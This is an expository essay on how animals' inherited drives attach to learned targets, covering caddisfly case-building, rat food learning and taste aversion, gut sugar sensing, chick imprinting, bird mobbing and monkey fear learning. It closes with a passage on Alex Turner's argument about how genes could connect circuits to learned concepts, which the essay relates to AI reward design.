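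In *PVC and PET microplastics in caddisfly (Lepidostoma basale) cases reduce case stability*, Ehlers, Al Najjar and colleagues (2020) tested how larvae choose between sand and plastic. They gently pushed 50 larvae out of their cases and put each in a jar of building material for 48 hours. Ten jars contained only sand, and the others also contained either PVC or PET, both common plastics, in pieces the size of the sand grains.

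Of the 38 larvae that built cases in the jars with plastic, 30 started with plastic and later switched to sand. Ehlers and colleagues suggest that plastic, being lighter, covers a naked larva faster, and that sand later weighs the case down. The plastic ends of the cases often floated upwards. They also cite a study in which bees began their brood cells with plastic and then switched to natural material.

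Despite the switch, the finished cases still contained plastic. In the jars with the most plastic, it made up only 2% of the material by weight, yet the portable cases from those jars contained an average of 3.5 to 4 pieces of plastic per grain of sand. The larvae may have preferred plastic, or the light pieces may have lain on top of the sand where they were easiest to reach.

The researchers then pressed on the cases until they broke. Cases with more plastic tended to be weaker. From the loads they report, the average PET case broke at about 1.4 newtons and the average PVC case at 2.4, compared with 2.7 for a case of pure sand. They also saw looser silk in the cases with plastic, so silk may stick less well to plastic than to sand.

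This evidence is thin. It comes from six PET cases, five PVC cases and one sand case. Two of the PVC cases, with 3% and 29% plastic, were stronger than the sand case. The PET cases were also about 75% wider than the sand case, and wider tubes are generally easier to crush. The experiment did not test whether predators break into more of the plastic cases.

Larvae that build with leaves make a similar compromise. Valentine (2022), in *Caddisfly Larvae are a Driver of Plastic Litter Breakdown*, offered them leaves and a film of polylactic acid, a biodegradable plastic. They preferred the leaves, but even with plenty available, they cut up and used some of the film.

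A zebra finch that has built with flexible string chooses differently next time because it has learned from the experience. A caddisfly larva might cope with a new material without learning, by checking the size, weight and fit of each piece. This test works even on the first flake of gold a larva touches, because the flake only has to fit the case. But the larva can check only what it can feel while building, so if silk holds plastic too loosely to withstand a trout's bite, the larva may not detect the weakness until a trout attacks.

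The change from plastic to sand could come from learning or from a fixed building sequence that uses light pieces first and heavy ones later. Researchers could test this by removing a larva's finished case and offering the larva the same mixture again. A larva that had learned that plastic makes a poor case should start with sand, while one following a fixed sequence should start with plastic again.

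## Rats and mice choosing foods they have never met

A caddisfly larva can feel a grain of sand before gluing it in place, but a rat often can't tell from the look or taste of an unfamiliar food whether it contains vitamins or poison. It has to eat some to find out, and the effects may take hours to appear. Sodium is an exception, because rats recognise it by taste.

### A hunger for one taste

*Salt appetite*, a review of the hormones involved, cites Curt Richter's 1936 report that rats without adrenal glands, which lose too much sodium, kept themselves alive by drinking strong salt water. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes an experiment that makes it unlikely that those rats had simply learned that salt made them feel better.

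A student of the psychologist George Wolf depleted rats of sodium and then gave them a salt solution for the first time. Within seconds of tasting it, they licked it vigorously, even when it was so strong that rats normally avoid it. They also drank sodium bicarbonate but hardly touched potassium chloride or calcium chloride. Their ordinary food had contained some salt, but they had presumably never been short of sodium before, so they had no chance to learn that salt cures the shortage.

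Rats still have to learn where to find sodium, and they can do so before they need it. Krieckhaus and Wolf taught thirsty rats to press a lever for water or for one of several salt solutions. They then depleted the rats of sodium, let them drink all the water they wanted and disconnected the lever. Rats that had earlier received a sodium salt from the lever pressed it two to three times as much as rats that had received water, potassium or calcium. Sodium-trained rats that were not short of sodium showed no such increase. The rats had apparently remembered where the salty taste came from, even though they had not needed sodium when they learned it.

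Salt hunger can lead a rat to any new source of sodium, because the taste stays the same, but it fails when a taste is misleading. Spector notes that rats treat the taste of lithium almost exactly like sodium, and lithium makes them so ill that researchers use it as a standard poison. A salt-hungry rat that had never tasted lithium would probably drink it readily the first time.

### A hunger that works by trial

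Rats that lack thiamine (vitamin B1) also change what they eat, but they seem to do it by learning. *Appetitive conditioning with recovery from thiamine deficiency as the unconditioned stimulus* (Zahorik and Maier, 1969) describes 20 rats fed a diet low in thiamine. Fifteen of them drank only water with a single flavour (anise, banana or vanilla). After 20 days the rats were drinking about half as much as before, which the researchers took as a sign of deficiency.

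Each rat then got a new flavour and, after a few swallows, an injection of thiamine. The researchers put it back on the old flavour until it was deficient again, and repeated the cycle until it had received four injections. Finally they offered the rats the old flavour, the one that had come with the injections, and one they had never tasted, all at once. The rats drank more of the flavour that had come with the injections than of either of the others, and still preferred it after a week of normal food had cured them.

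The psychologist Paul Rozin had proposed a simpler explanation for such preferences. A deficient rat may only learn to avoid the food that made it ill, and then try others until one keeps it healthy. SSIB, a society for research on eating and drinking, credits him with tracing thiamine hunger to this kind of avoidance. Zahorik and Maier tested his idea by adding the third flavour, since a rat that had only learned to avoid the old flavour should like the other two equally.

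Their result counts against Rozin's explanation, but it isn't decisive. Rats are wary of new flavours, and the recovery flavour was familiar by the time of the test. If the rats avoided the new flavour because it was new and the deficiency flavour because it had come with illness, they would also have drunk mostly the recovery flavour. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a flavour that the rats knew well but had not tasted while becoming deficient or recovering.

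On either explanation, a rat can find a food containing thiamine without being able to taste thiamine. The drive does not specify which food to prefer, and the rat learns this from changes in its own health. It can also learn the wrong preference. The rats in this experiment got the vitamin by injection, so the flavour they came to prefer had done nothing for them.

Protein is harder to classify. *Protein Appetite Drives Macronutrient-Related Differences in Ventral Tegmental Area Neural Activity* (2021) describes rats that had tasted a protein drink and a carbohydrate drink while on a normal diet. A week after the researchers switched them to a low-protein diet, the rats licked more for the protein, although they had not had either drink since the switch. They may have recognised the taste of protein or remembered how each drink had affected them.

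Animals do not always choose well. *How Micronutrient Status May Affect Eating Behavior* (2026) recounts that the idea of nutritional wisdom lost favour partly because farm animals eat unhealthy amounts of concentrated feed when they can. Old habits also interfere. In experiments that SSIB describes, rats kept choosing sugar over casein, a milk protein, in the place where they had learned to do so. In a different maze, where they had to form a new habit, they chose what their bodies needed.

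### What rats will blame for illness

A rat that becomes ill an hour after a meal has seen, heard and smelled many things since then, so it needs some way to pick out the food as the cause. John Garcia came across the answer while studying low doses of radiation. His rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where it came in glass. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste, which the rats had linked to the effects of the radiation.

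*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes a famous 1966 experiment in which Garcia and Koelling let rats drink saccharin-sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. They made some rats ill with lithium or radiation and gave others electric shocks to the feet. They then tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

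Because the results crossed over, the explanation cannot be that tastes are easier to learn about or that illness is a stronger punishment than shock. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. His group then repeated the experiment with food pellets and found that shocked rats avoided pellets of a certain size and ill rats avoided pellets of a certain taste.

Domjan points out that neither experiment had a control group. Illness might make a rat wary of all tastes for a while, and shock might make it wary of all lights and noises, without the rat linking any two events. Miller and Domjan later found that both effects exist, although neither lasts long. So they ran a version in which each rat tasted saccharin or saw a light just once. One group then got lithium the same day and a shock the next day, and another got them in the opposite order. By the time of the test,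 all these rats had been both ill and shocked, and they differed only in what had directly followed the cue.

Rats that had tasted saccharin before becoming ill almost stopped drinking it, and rats that had seen a light before a shock almost stopped drinking from the spout that turned on the light. The researchers found no sign of learning when saccharin had come before a shock or the light before illness.

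An adult rat might have learned this bias from a lifetime of eating and getting hurt. To test that, Gemberling and Domjan used one-day-old pups, whose eyes and ears are still closed, and replaced the light with the feel of a cardboard surface. Illness made the pups avoid the taste, and shock made them avoid the cardboard, so the bias is very probably inherited.

So rats inherit an expectation about which kinds of event can cause which, and they learn the particular flavour from experience. This one rule covers any poison, even a newly invented one, as long as it has a taste and acts fairly quickly.

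### Linking a meal to an illness hours later

Rats can learn a taste aversion when illness follows up to 6 or even 12 hours after the taste, according to studies that Zahorik and Maier cite. To investigate how the brain bridges such a gap, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave mice a sweet grape drink and made them ill with a lithium injection 30 minutes later. Mice new to the drink strongly avoided it two days later, but mice that had already drunk it on four days without harm still preferred it to water.

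The researchers then recorded from neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in learning about danger. The new flavour activated 34% of these neurons, compared with 11% for water. Almost all the neurons that responded to the flavour became less active once the mice stopped drinking, but the signal of illness later reactivated them, so the brain does not simply keep them active until illness comes. The neurons reactivated most strongly also responded more to the flavour when the mice next tasted it. Stimulating the neurons that carry the illness signal was enough to create an aversion without lithium.

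*A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* (Fleming, Pauli and colleagues, 2026) describes part of the chemistry that links a new flavour to later illness. Some neurons release acetylcholine in the amygdala when a mouse drinks something new and again when it becomes ill. In brain slices, acetylcholine made amygdala neurons more responsive for long enough to help link the two events. Mice with less of this signal learned weaker aversions.

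The rule works poorly for some poisons. If a poison has no taste, the rat can learn to avoid the food that contained it but not the poison itself. When a poison takes days to act, the rat has eaten many meals that could have caused the illness. Rozin's rats could learn about a deficiency that developed slowly, but they had presumably eaten little besides the deficient diet for weeks.

Rats can also misjudge familiar food. A rat that suddenly falls ill tends not to blame a food it has eaten safely many times, and it is usually right. But if that food has become contaminated, the rat may eat it again.

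Rats and mice also learn to avoid harmless foods. Nearly every aversion in these experiments was a mistake, since neither saccharin nor the grape drink had made the animals ill. In the wild, an infection that happens to follow a new food would have the same effect. Avoiding a harmless food does little harm if there is other food nearby, whereas eating a poison twice could be fatal, so selection may well have favoured animals that form aversions too readily.

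### Sugar without sweetness

Rats and mice also learn from a food's good effects, and the most detailed evidence about which effects matter comes from experiments on sugar. Sweetness used to be a reliable sign of sugar, but artificial sweeteners are sweet and provide almost no energy. If sweetness were the only reward, mice would have no reason to prefer sugar to an equally attractive sweetener.

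de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, studied mice that could not taste sweetness. These mice still came to prefer sugar solution. Drinking it also released dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning, in a part of the brain where tasty food normally has that effect. In a similar test in *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* (2013), two groups of sweet-blind mice chose the side where they had drunk sugar, and not the side with sweetener, 70% and 79% of the time.

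In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave ordinary mice one bottle of glucose and one of the sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths they at first liked about equally. Within two days the mice were drinking almost entirely from the glucose bottle. Mice that cannot taste sweetness made the same switch.

Tan and colleagues traced the signal from the gut to the brain. SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into the cells of the gut wall, helps detect the sugar. A signal then travels up the vagus nerve and activates a group of neurons in the brainstem. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the mice still chose either sweet drink over water but no longer learned to prefer glucose to sweetener. The attraction to sweetness and the learned preference for sugar therefore depend on separate circuits.

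Activating the brainstem neurons artificially also created a preference. Eight mice chose between cherry and grape drinks, one sweeter than the other, and took only 18% of their drink from the less sweet one. The researchers had altered the neurons so that a drug would activate them, and they added this drug to the less sweet drink. After two days, the mice took 61% of their drink from it. Tan and colleagues say that the mice "completely switched" their preference, although 61% is well short of the near-total preference for glucose.

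### A sensor that responds to the molecule

De Araujo and colleagues attributed their result to calories, which would mean that the gut measures energy. Tan and colleagues tested this with MDG, a glucose-like molecule that the body cannot use as fuel.

| Substance | Provides energy | Activates the glucose-sensing vagal neurons | Mice learn to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
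| MDG | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fructose | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Acesulfame K | No | Rarely | No |

The sensor makes mistakes in both directions. It responds to MDG, which is useless as food, and mostly fails to respond to fructose, which is a source of energy. So the sensor detects a cue to the food's value rather than measuring that value directly, though this cue is one step closer to nutrition than sweetness is. It works because glucose in ordinary food provides energy, and mice do not encounter MDG outside a laboratory.

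Energy does seem to matter at a later stage. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* (2018) compared flavours that mice had tasted while glucose or MDG flowed into their stomachs. The mice strongly preferred the glucose flavours. Infusing glucose into the vein that runs from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine, but infusing MDG did not. These results are compatible with Tan's, because mice can prefer MDG to sweetener and still prefer glucose to MDG. Mice apparently check a sweet food in at least two ways after swallowing it, and MDG passes only the first check.

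The route to the brain is less certain. *Learning of food preferences*, a 2021 review, cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the branches of the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. Perhaps the signal from the liver's blood supply reaches the brain another way. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (2022) found that the vagus nerve as a whole responds to both sugars and sweeteners, so the brain must distinguish them by which fibres are active or by what those fibres release.

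Fat works in a similar way, according to *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022). But *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (2026) cautions that the mouse experiments do not establish that the same mechanisms determine children's food choices.

### When the need is met

A food becomes less rewarding once an animal has had enough of it. This is called satiation, and sodium gives a clear example. A sodium-depleted rat eagerly drinks salt water it would normally avoid, and loses this eagerness when its sodium returns to normal.

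Satiation limits the damage a false cue can do, and designers could give an AI system's reward a similar limit. A rat with enough sodium has little interest in salty tastes, so it is unlikely to drink much lithium either. But lithium does not relieve a sodium shortage, so a rat with no source of real sodium would stay hungry for salt, and its only protection would be becoming ill and learning to avoid the taste.

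Neither taste nor the relief of a need is very rewarding alone. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes rats that could press a bar to send food straight into their stomachs. In some studies, they learned to press it only when each delivery came with a taste of saccharin, although saccharin alone was not enough. In another experiment, hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk, but only walked to one where the milk went directly into the stomach. An animal that responds to the combination is harder to mislead than one that responds to taste alone.

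The limit is also loose. *Matching salt intake to physiological need in rats using foraging protocols* notes that depleted rats often drink more salt than they need. *Salt appetite* reports that rats drank nearly twice as much after a second depletion as after a first, even if they had no salt to drink the first time. The increased intake might be useful preparation for a place where sodium is scarce, but it is wasteful where salt is plentiful.

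The limit looks even weaker for sugar. Tan's mice had all the food they wanted and were not thirsty, yet they kept drinking glucose. Tan and colleagues put average sugar consumption in the United States at under 10 pounds a year in the 1800s and over 100 pounds today. Too much sugar may also do harm that doesn't come from its calories. In *High-Sugar Consumption Induces Anxiety-Like Behavior via Activating the Glutamatergic Neurons* (2026), two weeks of sugary drinks made mice behave more anxiously. MDG had the same effect and acesulfame K did not, so sensing the sugar seems to have been enough to cause the change.

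### Drugs that skip the food

Sweeteners activate the tongue's sensors and MDG activates the gut's, but the pathway can also be activated further along. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors*, a 2026 review, describes mice that worked to switch on the vagal neurons from their own upper gut, which also raised dopamine. This happened only with neurons on the right side of the body.

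Addictive drugs act on the dopamine system itself. Cocaine blocks the protein that clears dopamine away, so dopamine builds up. Morphine frees dopamine neurons from inhibition, and amphetamine makes neurons release more dopamine. A drug can therefore be rewarding without looking or tasting like anything useful or supplying any nutrient.

For the same reason, drugs avoid the usual limit on consumption. Food fills the stomach and leads the gut to release hormones that reduce appetite, such as GLP-1, but a dose of cocaine contains nothing to digest. *Mechanisms of GLP-1 in Modulating Craving and Addiction* (2025) reports that activating GLP-1 receptors in the brainstem makes laboratory animals take less of both food and drugs. So GLP-1 can reduce drug-taking, but cocaine does not trigger its release as a meal would.

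The effects of drugs depend partly on the gut, however. Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026), in *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm in mice. These mice liked rich food as much as other mice did, but would not work as hard for it. They were less active than other mice after cocaine, and did not come to prefer the place where they had received it. Morphine also had a weaker effect on their activity. A low dose of amphetamine produced a weaker preference for the place where they had received it, but twice that dose produced a normal preference.

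The same operation also stopped mice from preferring a place where they had run in a wheel, and running, like a drug, supplies no nutrients. The vagus nerve therefore probably helps to set how strongly the dopamine system responds to rewards in general, rather than helping the gut check drugs, and a large enough dose can override that setting.

A mouse that starts on sweetener can correct its choice within two days, because glucose produces a stronger signal from the gut. Cocaine changes the dopamine signal the mouse would have to learn from, so taking more of the drug can strengthen the preference instead of correcting it.

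## Young birds that learn whom to follow and what to mob

A rat can learn about a food from the food's effects on its body, but a newly hatched chick has to stay near its mother before it has any experience of getting lost. Similarly, a blackbird that waited for an owl to attack might not survive. Chicks inherit an urge to follow and blackbirds an urge to harass enemies, but both have to learn much of what to follow or harass. A learned target is the object or category that an animal learns from experience to direct a drive at, where the inherited drive only partly specifies it.

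### Fifteen minutes with a red box

In filial imprinting, a young animal becomes attached to something just by seeing, hearing or smelling it for a while. This is easiest to study in birds that can walk soon after hatching, such as chickens and ducks. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* credits Douglas Spalding with first describing imprinting and Lorenz's work with making it famous. The young bird approaches a conspicuous object, learns what it looks like, and from then on follows it and avoids unfamiliar objects.

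McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, describes the usual laboratory test. Researchers show a chick either a rotating red box lit from inside or a similar blue cylinder, and later let it run towards one or the other. The preference score is the percentage of the chick's running that is towards the familiar object, so 50 means no preference. Fifteen minutes of exposure is enough to produce a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour gives much the same score, but when chicks were shown the other object the next day, those that had trained for an hour kept more of their original preference.

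Learning can also overcome a chick's initial preference. In one experiment that McCabe reviews, researchers first tested which of two objects each chick preferred, then trained the chick on the other. After two hours of exposure, the average score for the training object had risen from 39.8 to 73.0.

Imprinting happens most readily in a sensitive period of a few days after hatching. The attachment helps to end this period, because an imprinted chick avoids new objects and so gets little chance to learn about them. The period is not a strict deadline, however. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes experiments in which chicks imprinted on one coloured object and then, after long exposure to a second, came to prefer it. When the researchers isolated such chicks for three days, the preference for the first object returned. So a chick that imprints on the wrong object can come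 to prefer another, but it may later go back to the first.

With more time, chicks learn a very specific target. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl, they could tell it from another with similar plumage. A genome could not describe one particular hen, though it could perhaps describe hens in general.

### A bias towards heads

Chicks will imprint on a box, but they don't find all objects equally attractive. Gabriel Horn's research group discovered this while studying a forebrain region that chicks need for imprinting. McCabe explains that damage to this region abolished chicks' learned preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders, but only weakened their preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor. Something besides imprinting apparently drew chicks to the fowl.

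Mark Johnson and Horn then tried to find out which part of the fowl attracted chicks. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019) summarise the results in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*. Chicks with no visual experience preferred an intact stuffed hen to a box covered with small, jumbled pieces of hen skin. But they showed no preference between the intact hen and a hen's head mounted on a box. They also showed no preference between the hen and a duck, or even between the hen and a polecat, which eats birds. Johnson and Horn concluded that the head and neck attract chicks, and that the head need not be a hen's.

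Most of that evidence is failures to find a difference, which could simply mean that the tests were not sensitive enough. Rosa-Salva and colleagues therefore looked for active preferences. They hatched chicks in the dark and played them three hours of rhythmic music, because the bias appears only after some stimulation, which need not be visual. About two days after hatching, each chick spent half an hour in a running wheel between two stuffed animals.

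The first experiment repeated the original comparison. Ten of the 12 chicks ran further towards the intact hen, one ran further towards the jumbled hen, and one ran equally far towards both. On average, the chicks did 63% of their running towards the intact hen, so the bias is real but modest. In another experiment, 11 chicks preferred a duck with its wings covered to a duck with its head covered. This is direct evidence that the head matters, and that it can be another species' head. With two polecats, 14 chicks showed no such preference. A sample that small could miss a weak effect, but the bias may be less general than Johnson and Horn thought.

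Newly hatched chicks also favour red objects, things that start moving by themselves, and face-like patterns. These preferences seem to vary genetically. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* compared three breeds and found that all preferred a stuffed hen in the first five minutes of the test but then diverged. According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, chicks become more strongly attached to an object they were already inclined to approach.

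The chick's bias toward heads and its imprinting seem to use different mechanisms, since McCabe reports that a nerve poison impaired imprinting but not the bias. The bias brings the chick close to something that is probably a parent, and the chick learns through imprinting which individual to follow.

### The incubator room

When a hen raises the chicks, this combination rarely goes wrong. The first large moving thing with a head that they meet is almost always their mother, and most of the smaller ones are their siblings. Polecats sometimes visit nests, but a chick that meets one first is unlikely to survive, whatever its preferences. So there has been little selection for a more precise description of a hen.

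An incubator room has no hen, so the moving animal near the chick is a person. Like a hen, a person has a head, starts moving without a push, and returns many times a day. The chick's inherited bias still leads it to an animal, but nothing in the room can teach the chick which species it belongs to.

A chick that follows its keeper may be safe in captivity, but it tends to have trouble when it has to live among its own kind or find a mate. Early companions can influence whom a bird later courts. This effect, called sexual imprinting, is normally useful. McCabe describes Japanese quail that preferred their first cousins to the birds they had grown up with. A preference for partners slightly different from familiar birds could limit inbreeding, provided the familiar birds are quail.

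Conservationists ran into this problem with whooping cranes, a rare North American species. In an Idaho project that began in the 1970s, they put whooping crane eggs in the nests of wild sandhill cranes. The sandhills raised the chicks, but as adults these whooping cranes did not pair with one another. According to the International Crane Foundation's *Into The Wild*, biologists who began a new population in Florida in 1993 had learned from Idaho to prevent chicks from imprinting on the wrong species. Captive whooping cranes or people dressed as cranes raised the Florida chicks.

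The ethologist Robert Horwich wore an early costume to work with five sandhill cranes until they were ten weeks old (Los Angeles Times, 1990). A grey sheet covered his body and a black patch hid his face. One sleeve ended in a puppet head, and cloth feathers covered the other. After their release, the cranes joined a wild group and migrated south with it. With only five birds and no comparison group, we can't tell how much the costume contributed, but the birds had clearly accepted wild cranes as company.

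Only people in costume handle a whooping crane chick from the moment it can see out of its egg, according to a photo caption from the USGS Patuxent Wildlife Research Center. The International Crane Foundation's *Raising Cranes* notes that the costume and puppet copy the colours and shape of an adult. This rough likeness is apparently good enough. Imprinting is imprecise enough for a chick to imprint on a person, which is also why a person in costume can stand in for a crane.

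A costume may not supply everything a parent does. Live Science's *Birds of a Feather* reports that whooping cranes raised this way tended to abandon their eggs. Some biologists suspected that crane parents pass on behaviour that people cannot teach, but John French, who led the project at Patuxent, said they could not identify any one thing the birds were doing wrong. Conditions where the birds were released could also be to blame. The International Crane Foundation and its partners later had captive adult cranes raise some of the chicks for release. If those birds abandon fewer eggs than costume-reared birds nesting at the same site, the lack of parental teaching would be a likelier explanation.

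### Blackbirds that mob a harmless bird

Many small birds mob predators by gathering round them, calling loudly and sometimes attacking. Mobbing can drive a predator away, and it shows young birds which animals are dangerous. In *The Adaptive Significance of Avian Mobbing*, Curio, Ernst and Vieth (1978) tested whether captive blackbirds can learn to recognise an enemy from other birds' mobbing.

The researchers arranged for two blackbirds to look at the same place but see different things. One bird, the teacher, saw an owl and mobbed it. The other, the observer, saw only an unfamiliar, harmless bird, which the teacher therefore appeared to be mobbing. For some observers, a plastic bottle of similar size replaced the harmless bird.

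Observers that had seen the harmless bird came to mob it about as strongly as they would a real predator. Those that had seen the bottle also mobbed it more than at first, but less than the others mobbed the bird. This suggests that blackbirds accept an animal as an enemy more readily than they accept an object. However, the experiment used only one bottle and one kind of bird, which differ in many ways, such as colour and whether they have eyes. Testing a range of objects, some with eyes painted on, would show which difference mattered.

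The observer blackbirds learned to mob the harmless bird even after they had become used to it. A blackbird's own uneventful experience therefore influenced it less than another bird's alarm. This makes sense if predators often sit quietly and a needless alarm does little harm.

*Cultural transmission of enemy recognition* (1978) reports that the habit could also pass from one blackbird to the next along a chain of at least six. The later birds learned from mistaken teachers, and nothing in the procedure could have corrected them. The same might happen in the wild, because a harmless bird that flies off when mobbed looks much like a retreating predator. By contrast, a finch that copies another's choice of nest material finds out how well the material works by building with it.

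*Social learning and culture in birds* describes how American crows that had been captured by people in distinctive masks mobbed anyone wearing such a mask. Other crows, including young ones, picked up the habit, which persisted for at least five years. In *Auditory risk recognition is socially transmitted across territory borders in wild birds*, Szymkowiak (2024) found that wood warblers can learn from their neighbours to treat samples of punk rock as a sign of danger. Evolution could not have prepared the birds for a particular mask or song, but they could direct an old drive at both.

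The crows had good reason to fear the masks, since the people wearing them had caught crows. A crow that had only seen others mob a mask had no such evidence, and would have learned the same thing even if the others had been wrong.

### Monkeys that learn to fear snakes but not flowers

The weaker response to the bottle hints that some targets are easier to learn than others. Rhesus monkeys provide stronger evidence. Those reared in laboratories are usually not afraid of snakes, but *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes an early experiment in which five of six monkeys became afraid after watching their parents react to snakes.

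In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) asked whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. Monkeys do not normally panic at flowers, so the researchers filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a large toy one, then edited the tapes to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Both versions showed the same frightened behaviour.

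In the first experiment, 22 laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one of the two versions, seeing 144 minutes of a frightened monkey over three to four weeks. Before and after, the researchers measured how long each monkey took to reach across a toy snake or flowers for food. At first, all reached quickly. Afterwards, those that had watched the snake tapes hesitated much longer over toy snakes than over wooden blocks, and showed more signs of distress. The others still reached across the flowers without hesitation.

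Snakes are animals and flowers are not, so the second experiment compared a toy crocodile with a toy rabbit. Twenty new monkeys watched tapes in which a monkey was afraid of one toy and calm near the other. Those that saw it fear the crocodile learned to fear the crocodile, but those that saw it fear the rabbit feared neither toy, so watching a frightened monkey had not simply made them nervous about reptiles.

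Perhaps the monkeys just noticed snakes more easily than flowers. Cook and Mineka had tried to rule this out by rewarding 13 monkeys with food for choosing the right picture. The six that solved all the problems learned about flowers at least as fast as about snakes. Heyes (1994), in *Social Learning in Animals*, was not persuaded, because the pictures differed from those in the fear experiments and the monkeys had to tell the snakes from a red square but the flowers from a blue diamond. If the red square was harder to tell from a snake than the blue diamond was from a flower, this could have hidden an advantage for snakes. Using the same shape in both problems would have avoided this.

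What the monkeys inherit is also unclear. They did not start out afraid of snakes, so they do not inherit the fear itself. They may inherit a stored image of a reptile or a sensitivity to some simpler feature, although the toys were neither slimy nor fast. Cook and Mineka suggest testing with turtles, which are reptiles but never preyed on monkeys, and testing primates that evolved where there were no dangerous snakes.

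### As reliable as the teacher?

A drive with a learned target can seemingly apply to objects that no gene could describe, but it is only as reliable as whoever supplies the target. The blackbirds are one example, and monkeys that learn from an overly calm teacher are another. In an experiment Heyes describes, some monkeys first watched another monkey reach calmly across snakes for food, while others watched it reach across wooden blocks. When both groups later watched a frightened monkey, the first group learned less fear. If the snakes had been venomous, the calm teacher would have harmed that group.

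A drive can also fail because an animal has no one to learn from. New Zealand robins learned to recognise a new predator after a single staged mobbing, according to *Responses to terrestrial nest predators by endemic and introduced Hawaiian birds*. In the Hawaiian study's own trials, introduced red-billed leiothrix mobbed a rat in all 12 trials, but native birds did so in only six of 19. Young native birds may be able to learn quickly that rats are dangerous, but they have few chances to do so if they seldom see other birds mob one.

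But the flower experiment is an exception. The monkeys had a teacher who was apparently terrified of flowers, yet they did not learn the fear. Because flowers are harmless, their inherited bias was a better guide than their teacher. If the flowers had been dangerous, the same bias would have been a handicap. Cook and Mineka note that people commonly fear snakes, spiders and heights but seldom guns or electrical outlets, although these are at least as likely to feature in a frightening experience. Narrowing what an animal readily learns to fear helps keep it from fearing harmless things, but also makes it harder to teach it about new dangers.

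Imprinting fits the claim less well, because a hen does not have to teach her chicks anything. The chick relies on her being there at the right time, which was a very safe assumption until people began hatching eggs in incubators. Crane keepers now go to some trouble to simulate a parent's presence.

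## How hardwired circuits could use concepts the brain has to learn

Inherited drives can respond to concepts an animal learns after birth, which raises the question of how a circuit that formed earlier can recognize them. A chick that has never seen anything still prefers a hen's head, so its genes must be able to build that bias in advance. But its attachment to one particular hen depends on neurons that come to represent her only after it hatches. Similarly, a finch that has learned to prefer stiff string for its nest must have some pattern of brain activity that represents stiff string. An inherited drive now responds to that pattern, even though no gene could have specified which neurons would take part.

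### Why genes cannot simply point at a concept

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that genes can't directly connect hardwired circuits to most learned concepts. His argument starts with engineers who want an AI system to value trees. After training, the system may well have a concept of a tree, but nobody can write a rule before training that finds it, because nobody can predict which parts of the network will hold it. Turner thinks genes likewise can't connect fear to a concept such as death, because the neurons that represent it have no fixed location.

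The senses are different, because nerve cells from the eye reach the brain at predictable places. Genes could therefore build a detector for something like cute faces and attach it to a reward. Turner accepts circuits of this kind, but doubts that any inherited circuit directly detects when people are thinking about their family or suspect a scam. He infers that people's more abstract values come from fairly simple inherited circuits and a great deal of learning.

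Turner argues that hardwired circuits can't rely on concepts forming in roughly the same place in everyone, because the brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about others too.

Turner once estimated about an 8% chance that genes directly access several such concepts. He later lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's 1950s criticism of the word "innate". Both figures are subjective estimates.

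### Finding a concept by its examples

One critic replied to Turner that genes would not need to fix a concept's location. They could in effect store a few rough pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, whichever neurons responded most strongly to those pictures would be the tree neurons, wherever they were. The pictures would only have to be accurate enough to pick out the tree concept from the others the brain had formed.

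The critic thought that genes could identify death in a similar way, as something that follows serious illness and leaves other creatures unable to act. If this is right, the drive would respond reliably to ordinary cases, which resemble its inherited examples, but unpredictably to cases far from them.

Turner agreed that such a scheme could work in principle but thought it would probably fail in practice, as many plausible ideas for controlling AI systems do. Another commenter suggested that genes could build a face detector and store the face a child sees most often, much like imprinting in chicks. Turner accepted this too, but said it would not locate the concept of "family". This matters for his argument but less for the child, because a drive can attach a child to the right people without using the general concept.

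Simple inborn cues can also help a brain form more abstract concepts. In an essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. They proposed that infants have an inborn detector for one object setting another in motion, and treat whatever caused the movement as a hand. If infants also have an inborn face detector, they can then learn where people are looking, because people tend to look towards hands. The working model makes this process plausible but does not show that infants learn this way.

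### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to Turner's conclusion on other grounds. He argued that genetic variants build slightly different brains and the variants that work better spread, as they do for hearts and eyes, so evolution never has to search a finished brain for a concept.

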